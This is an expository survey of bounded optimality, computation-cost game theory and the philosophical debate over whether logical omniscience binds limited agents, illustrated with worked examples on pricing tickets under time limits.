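Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose to evaluate programs instead of actions or deliberations. Their standard is bounded optimality. Let M be a machine, L the finite set of programs it can run, and p(E) the probability that it will face environment E. Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in E. A program is bounded-optimal if it achieves

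max over l in L of Σ p(E) V(l, M, E), summed over the environments E.

Time spent thinking doesn't have to be counted separately, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that searches for the perfect move runs out of time and loses, which lowers its value. A program that first computes how long to search is also a member of L, and the time this computation takes counts too. If that time is wasted, some program that doesn't spend it will have a higher value. Because L is finite, at least one program in it always meets the standard, even though no program on a real machine plays perfect chess under tournament rules.

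In one of their examples, an agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent then takes the best action it has found, or gets nothing if it has found none.

| Program | Average value |
| --- | --- |
| 2-second procedure | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0.21 |
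| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.25 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.21 |

The 7-second procedure gives the best answers but finishes only 30 per cent of the time. If the deadline were always at eight seconds, it would be the best program.

Russell and Subramanian apply the method to a simulated mail sorter that must read each postcode before the next letter arrives. It can use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. A sequence can start with a fast network, so the machine has a reading to act on if the next letter comes early.

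### Allowing for a faster machine

A program can miss the exact maximum because of a trivial inefficiency. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which resembles the way computer scientists compare algorithms. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀,

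V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, a fast enough machine would make the program at least as good as any rival running on the original machine, except perhaps in simple environments.

This makes it possible to build one program for many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing at first, runs the 2-second procedure twice, and then runs the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, it has an action worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At any moment, it has at least as good an action as any program in the table would have on the slower machine.

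But the looser standard shares a weakness with logical induction, since it places no limit on how badly the agent does below n₀. And if k is a billion, an agent that meets the standard may still do badly on the machine it actually has. Russell and Subramanian accept the standard only if k is not enormous.

### Games between players who pay for computation

Bounded optimality gives the agent a fixed machine. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) instead lets each player choose any program, and subtracts from the player's payoff a cost for the program's complexity, such as its running time, memory use or length. In the paper's opening example, a player gets $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. Standard game theory implies that the player should work out the answer, however long the number.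 In Halpern and Pass's model, the player does better to decline once the computation costs more than the extra dollar a correct answer earns.

Deducting points for computation also removes a basic guarantee of game theory, that finite games have an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Without deductions, the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose at random. Suppose a program that randomises loses 2 points and a program that always makes the same move loses 1. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well on average as randomising before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller. So neither player will randomise. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium. One exists again if randomising carries no deduction. This matters for any agent that relies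 on coin tosses to stay unpredictable to a bookie.

Deducting from players' payoffs for the memory they use can also make cooperation stable. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, the usual theory predicts that both players always defect. Halpern and Pass consider players who copy the opponent's previous move. Such a player would gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, but would need memory to count the rounds. If each round's payoff counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, a gain of 2 points in round 100 is worth about 0.012 at the start, so even a small deduction for memory would outweigh the gain.

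*I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011), an earlier version for a single agent, measures the value of information that only makes a calculation easier. For example, a safe contains a secret and opens to a combination of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so by the usual measure they are worth nothing. But suppose opening the safe is worth 10, and a program can try about a million combinations without penalty but loses 10 if it tries more. Knowing the first 20 digits raises its chance of opening the safe within that limit from about one in a million to certainty, because it can try every remaining combination. Those digits are therefore worth almost 10.

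The agent in this version can also be wrong about mathematics. It can assign probability to states in which a composite number is prime or a program takes more or less time to run than it really does. These are impossible worlds of the kind that Pettigrew uses, but here ruling them out takes computation.

### Taking only a few samples

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a similar approach to human judgment, called resource-rational analysis. They consider only procedures a human mind could carry out, and look for the one with the best average result after subtracting a penalty for the time and mental effort it takes. They then compare that procedure with what people do.

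For example, suppose the sampling agent from Zollman and Dorst's discussion of Reflection has an underlying credence of 0.7 in a claim, so each sample favours the claim with probability 0.7. The agent answers yes or no by the majority of its samples and scores 1 for a correct answer.

| Samples | Chance of a correct answer | Net value at 0.01 a sample | Net value at 0.02 a sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
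| 1 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.585 | 0.535 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.580 | 0.510 |

With unlimited samples, the agent would be right 70 per cent of the time. If each sample carries a penalty of 0.01, it should stop at five, and if the penalty is 0.02, it should draw only one. If the agent draws one sample per question and is asked separately about a claim and its negation, it will say yes to both 21 per cent of the time.

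Such explanations are easy to overuse. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a large enough penalty for switching strategies can "explain" any behaviour. Resource-rational analysis has the same problem unless psychologists have independent evidence of how heavily to penalise the mental steps.

### When the best affordable program is incoherent

The best program an agent can run may have incoherent credences, as in this small example. Let A be the claim that one remote binary digit is 1, B the claim that another is 1, and C the claim that both are. The machine stores prices of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 for A, B and C, which are coherent. Before it has to post them, it has time to compute one digit and rewrite one price.

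The best use of that time is to compute the first digit and set the price of A to 1 or 0.

| Program | Prices of A, B and C | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute nothing | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.688 |
| Compute A and correct its price | 1 or 0, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.438 |
| Best program that is always coherent | 0.82 or 0.23, 0.41, 0.23 | 0.489 |

The second program is incoherent whether it finds A true or false. C should have the same price as B if A is true and a price of 0 if A is false, and in either case a bookie can take 0.25 from the agent for certain. The third program avoids this by choosing fixed prices that fit either result, but then it can use only part of what it has learned about A. With one more step to correct C, the machine could be both coherent and more accurate.

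Any real machine can easily repair three prices, but fitting thousands of prices to a new result can be as hard as the satisfiability problem. An agent that waited until every repair was finished might never act.

How we score programs also matters. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) treats the price of a mathematical claim as the output of a program with limited resources. MacFie points out that if we judge a program by its worst result, a constant price of 1/2 is optimal unless the program can solve the problem exactly. Any program that can't will price at least one claim at 1/2 or on the wrong side of it, so its squared error there is at least 0.25, and a constant price of 1/2 never does worse than that. But a constant price of 1/2 is grossly incoherent. For the ten possible values of a digit of pi, the prices total 5, when they should total 1.

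### Finding the program

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, the number of programs that could fit on an eight-megabyte computer has about 20 million digits, so nobody can test them all. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve beyond simple designs. For the mail sorter, choosing among 40 networks allows about a trillion ordered sequences, but a method that builds the best sequence step by step needs only about a million operations. This method works because the designers know each network's speed and accuracy and don't have to consider any other kind of program.

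So the regress has moved from the agent to the designer. Halpern and Pass don't count the work of finding the best program against their players, because they assume the players have enough experience to know it. MacFie assumes an analyst who can always evaluate the candidates, admits that no such analyst exists, and sets the regress aside as too complicated to model.

Leaving the search for a good program to somebody else still helps when the program will run many times. If a search costs $1,000 and improves each decision by $0.10, it pays for itself after 10,000 decisions. An agent facing a single choice can't spread the cost this way. An agent that has to redesign itself while it acts can't leave the search to somebody else, because the time it spends searching is part of its own running time.

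The best program also depends on which environments the designer expects. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a bookie sometimes appears and takes the 0.25, and we add the agent's loss to its squared error. The incoherent program is better than the always-coherent one if the bookie appears less than about a fifth of the time, and worse if he appears more often. A designer who expects honest questions and one who expects bookies can therefore disagree about whether the program should always be coherent, and the definition of bounded optimality doesn't determine which of them is right.

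For mathematical questions, it can be unclear what the distribution should cover. If a program will only face one question, the best program prints the true answer without calculating anything. MacFie concludes that we can meaningfully judge uncertainty only over a whole set of questions. "Is this 100-digit number prime?" belongs to an obvious set, but the twin prime conjecture doesn't, so the credence a good program gives it will depend on which other conjectures the designer groups with it.

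## Whether the ideal still binds an agent that cannot meet it

An agent has ten seconds to price two tickets on the product of 4,729 and 8,316. One pays 1 if the product is more than 39 million, and the other pays 1 if its thousands digit is odd. Long multiplication would take the agent a minute and give 39,326,364, so the first ticket is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. If coherence covers arithmetic, these are the only coherent prices. Philosophers disagree about whether this requirement applies to an agent that has no time to meet it.

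### Falling short without blame

Christensen argued in 2004 that the ideal still binds an agent that cannot meet it. He compares two people, Cherry and Kelly, who are both confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly's failure is irrational, because the conclusion follows from what she already accepts. Christensen argues that removing every failure of this kind would produce a logically omniscient agent.

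Christensen uses this ideal to rank agents, and an agent can fall short of it without deserving blame. He compares this to chess, where Garry Kasparov plays very well but not perfectly, and we can say so without blaming him.

*Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies, 2015) defends the same ideal against an objection from Richard Foley. Knowing every ordinary fact would also be an ideal, but nobody thinks rationality requires it, so Foley sees no reason to treat logic differently. Smithies answers by imagining a demon who makes falsehoods seem true. Somebody the demon deceives about her surroundings can be perfectly rational and still be wrong about nearly everything, but he damages her rationality if he makes contradictions seem true to her.

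However, the demon's victim gets elementary logic wrong, so she is not much like someone who can't immediately name a digit of a long product. Smithies deals with such cases by separating two standards. Ordinary standards allow for human limits and tolerate some logical ignorance, but any logical ignorance is a shortfall by ideal standards, which ignore those limits.

Smithies also holds that a logical truth justifies certainty in itself, and that no experience can remove this justification. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* objects that this is dogmatic, because even an agent that never makes mistakes should become less confident given evidence that its reasoning is faulty. Suppose an agent multiplies correctly, then learns from a reliable test that it gets one in ten such calculations wrong. A credence of about 0.9 in its answer seems sensible, but Smithies's ideal is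 still 1. On his account, the evidence can stop the agent from using its justification but doesn't remove it.

Christensen himself acknowledged this difficulty in a 2007 passage that *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) quotes. He wrote that even someone who had never made a mistake in balancing a chequebook would be irrational to be absolutely certain of a proof's conclusion. If that is right, responding well to evidence can require being less than certain of a logical truth, and logical omniscience is a questionable ideal even for an agent with unlimited time.

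### Commitment and performance

Isaac Levi distinguished an agent's commitments from its performance to explain how an ideal can bind an agent that can't meet it. An agent that accepts the rules of arithmetic is committed to everything that follows from them, including the product of any two numbers. If it is unsure of a product's thousands digit, its performance falls short but the commitment remains, just as someone who can't repay a loan today still owes the money. The agent should improve its performance where it can, through training or aids such as a calculator. *The problem of logical omniscience, the preface paradox, and doxastic commitments* (Skovgaard-Olsen, 2017) applies Robert Brandom's related distinction between the commitments people acknowledge and the further commitments that follow from those.

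Levi's distinction explains why an agent that finishes a calculation has found out what it was already committed to, rather than changed its mind about arithmetic. But the agent can't use the distinction to set a price. It is committed to pricing the ticket on the odd digit at 0, but doesn't know that. It is also committed to the answers to infinitely many other multiplications, and needs some further principle to decide which are worth working out.

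### Whether rationality requires speed

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects omniscience even as an ideal. He distinguishes two meanings of "ideally rational". The phrase can describe an agent whose limits we ignore for convenience, as physicists ignore friction. Omniscience is then only a simplification, and we have no reason to accept its implausible results. The phrase can also describe an agent that obeys every norm of rationality perfectly. That agent would be omniscient only if some norm required unlimited speed and memory, and Dogramaci thinks "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality. He admits that he has no deeper argument for this and relies on our understanding of the concept.

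Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake using Gilbert Harman's proposal that people shouldn't clutter their minds with pointless consequences, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". In Dogramaci's version, people must believe a consequence of what they know only if they both are, or ought to be, interested in it and could infer it simply or have already recognised it. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and she could find out in a single step. Dogramaci also rejects the chess comparison, because believers can leave a question alone, unlike chess players, who have to make a move.

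The agent with the two tickets is more like the chess player, since it has to post prices and has good reason to be interested in the answers. Dogramaci's theory excuses it for a different reason, which is that it isn't in a position to know the digit. He amends Hacking's axioms so that an agent must be certain of a claim it has considered if it can know it, even if it doesn't yet. Otherwise, an agent could escape the requirement by refusing to draw obvious conclusions. But he assumes nobody can know a remote consequence without a proof. He adds norms for how credences should change during reasoning, so an agent that has completed the multiplication must become certain of the digit because of that calculation.

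This depends heavily on what "can" means. The agent can know the digit given a minute but not given ten seconds, and Dogramaci does not analyze what it takes to be in a position to know something.

### What to hold fixed

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) uses a standard theory of "ought" to reconcile the two sides. On this theory, what somebody ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which circumstances we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true. Similarly, the agent ought to price its tickets at 1 and 0, but given that it has only ten seconds, it ought to do something else.

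On this view, "ought" implies "can" only relative to what we hold fixed, so an agent's inability to meet the ideal doesn't show that the ideal is false. The ideal can also still guide an agent that falls short of it, just as library rules cover both returning books on time and paying fines for late ones.

However, Carr argues that only the ideal has a firm basis, and raises two objections to standards that allow for limits. The first is that they depend on convention. If someone inferred directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares, the inference would be valid, but we would call it a lucky guess. Carr's explanation, which draws on Dogramaci's work, is that people share a small set of approved rules so they can trust what others tell them. Many other sets would work equally well, so the choice is arbitrary.

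The second charge is that these standards change with context, and no choice of context is privileged. We usually excuse mistakes that result from limited memory or processing speed, but not those that result from overconfidence or a tendency to reason badly. All of these are cognitive limitations, and Carr doubts that a principled line separates the ones that excuse mistakes from the ones that don't.

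### Judging the method

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) replies to both charges. He thinks rational thought, like rational physical action, depends on what an agent can do and how much time and effort it takes. Nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and someone who could walk from Oxford to London might still be irrational to do so when there is a train.

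He therefore concentrates more on how an agent thinks than on the credences it ends up with. He argues that people are often rational to use heuristics, which are quick methods that ignore some evidence or skip some inferences. A heuristic can be good in one environment and bad in another, so a single failure doesn't show that using it was irrational. He treats inquiry as a kind of practical decision-making in a later book, which Peláez discusses in *What Makes Inquiry Distinctive*.

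On the reading Thorstad adopts, a credence produced by a good method may still be irrational, but criticising only the credence is misleading if the agent could have avoided it only by wasting effort. This reading is compatible with keeping an ideal for credences, though he sympathises with the stronger view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it depends on an agent's limits.

He responds to the charge of convention by arguing that a theory of bounded rationality can use accuracy, coherence or overall value as its standard, and that none of these depends on what a community has agreed. His view also conflicts with shared rules that ignore differences in ability, since it may require an agent that can calculate faster to calculate more.

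He replies to the charge about context that we should hold fixed an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of its mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of somebody's working memory but not the beliefs they currently hold in it. The distinction sorts Carr's examples correctly. Processing speed and storage are architectural, whereas overconfidence results from how somebody has reasoned, and the same architecture would allow them to reason better.

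The reply works well for people, who can't change their architecture when they have to make a choice. It works less well for an agent that can rewrite its own program or add processors, as some embedded agents could. If the agent with the tickets could double its speed in two seconds, its current speed would no longer be an excuse. We would have to consider what the agent could change before the deadline, and what it would have to give up to do so.

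### When coherence is not the next best thing

Julia Staffel treats the ideal as something to approximate. She and De Bona showed that some path towards coherence makes an agent both more accurate and less exploitable. This answers the complaint that an unreachable ideal is useless, but only for agents that can move along such a path.

Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality* describes an agent that cannot meet the ideal. Anna knows that a claim P has a 0.6 chance of being true, but some defect keeps her credence in P at 0.8 or higher. She can freely choose her credence in not-P.

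| Credences in P and not-P | Expected squared error | Average loss to a bookie who knows the chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (coherent) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (incoherent) | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Daoust calculates the errors and concludes that Anna should choose the incoherent pair. The last column, where the bookie trades one ticket on each claim, supports the same choice. Against the coherent pair, he sells the overpriced ticket on P and buys the underpriced one on not-P, for an average gain of 0.20 on each. Against the incoherent pair, he can make a Dutch book by selling both tickets for a certain total gain of 0.20, but he can't average more than that. Anna therefore loses less on average with the incoherent pair.

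Some philosophers say that deliberating agents should never consider incoherent combinations of attitudes. Daoust replies that some requirements belong together, so that satisfying only some of them can be harmful. Suppose a man should visit his grandmother on Sunday and phone to tell her he is coming. If he isn't going to visit, phoning makes things worse.

Anna keeps part of the ideal, because she judges her options by expected accuracy, which a perfect agent would also maximise. She gives up coherence because it no longer serves that aim. Konek's example of Joshua, whose decisions got worse as he became more coherent, supports a similar conclusion.

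Greco raises a deeper doubt by considering Harman's suggestion that human beliefs are all-or-nothing, because keeping a large body of probabilities up to date would be too complicated. If so, advice about improving credences assumes a starting point that people don't have. Greco proposes that a limited agent first builds a small model of its problem and then uses probabilities only within that model. The agent with the tickets might consider whether the digit is odd or even and ignore the possibility that it has misread the numbers. The model makes the calculation manageable, but choosing a good one is itself difficult, and the probability axioms don't help with that choice.

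### When the approximation replaces the ideal

Abram Demski argues for standards that bounded agents can fully satisfy. Approximating an ideal is hard because an agent that can't compute the ideal behaviour can't measure how far its own behaviour falls short. Copying part of an ideal policy can also leave an agent worse off, as it would have left Anna.

Demski observes that once researchers have a good theory of approximation, the original ideal can become much less important. His 2012 algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences began as an ideal that a computer could approximate. Garrabrant and Fallenstein modified it and noticed that the approximation had a useful property of its own. Research into such properties eventually produced logical induction, in which the coherent limit matters much less than what the agent learns on the way there.

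Demski finds a similar pattern in game theory. Many games have several equilibria, and the players' rationality doesn't determine which one they will reach. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that players who learn to make calibrated forecasts of one another converge to a correlated equilibrium. Such a learning rule applies from the first round, while the equilibrium describes only where play ends up. Demski thinks we would have less reason to call an equilibrium rational if no feasible way of learning led to it.

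He also gives an example where the ideal still applies. Some theorems show that an agent willing to take every improvement that makes nothing worse will end up acting as if it had probabilities and maximised expected value. Real agents often have to give up one thing to get another, and they need something like probabilities to decide whether the exchange is worthwhile, so describing them only by the improvements they take would not be enough.

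Hacking's revised axioms are also a standard that limited agents can meet, but he denied that any theory of this kind was normative. If he was right, his theorem shows which prices an equally informed bookie can exploit, but does not itself give the agent a reason to avoid them.

### Ten seconds and two tickets

Suppose the agent starts the long multiplication from the units digit, runs out of time, and prices both tickets at 0.5. It had time for one two-digit multiplication, so it could have rounded both numbers down and found that 4,700 × 8,300 is 39,010,000, which would have shown that the first ticket was certain to pay. It had no comparable shortcut for the thousands digit.

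| Position | Criticises | Excuses | Recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christensen and Smithies | Both prices, as short of the ideal | The second price, by ordinary standards | Prices of 1 and 0 |
| Levi | Both prices, as failures of performance | Failures the agent has no means to avoid | Better methods, training and aids |
| Staffel | Incoherence the agent could usefully reduce | Incoherence it can't reduce | Beneficial steps towards coherence |
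| Dogramaci | The first price, if the agent could have known the answer | The second price | Certainty once it has a proof |
| Thorstad | Starting from the units digit | The second price | Rounding first |
| Daoust | Insisting on coherence when that reduces accuracy | Incoherence that makes the best of a fixed fault | The best prices the agent can reach |

The two prices are equally bad by the ideal standard alone, since each is wrong by 0.5. But the agent could have done better on the first ticket, while it did about as well as it could on the second. Thorstad's approach identifies that difference directly. It still needs a standard for judging the answers, because rounding was the better method only if it led to a more accurate price.

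The agent can't use omniscience as a target for the second ticket, because it doesn't know whether the ideal price is 0 or 1, and moving away from 0.5 in either direction would raise its expected squared error. It can still make its prices for "odd" and "even" sum to 1, because it knows that exactly one of them is true. If it priced "odd" at 0.5 and "even" at 0.7, it would normally have no excuse. But if a defect kept the price of "even" at 0.7, it would be better, by Daoust's reasoning, to leave "odd" at 0.5.

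An agent that prices the second ticket at 0 on a hunch reaches the ideal price by luck. Thorstad can criticise the method, and Smithies can also criticise the agent. Smithies distinguishes having a justification for a belief from basing the belief on it, and a hunch isn't based on the arithmetic that justifies the price.

If the agent has a full minute and nothing better to do with it, all these positions favour multiplying. They disagree again if the minute is worth more than the ticket could earn. Thorstad would still excuse a price of 0.5, because multiplying would waste time, whereas Smithies would count that price as a departure from ideal rationality.
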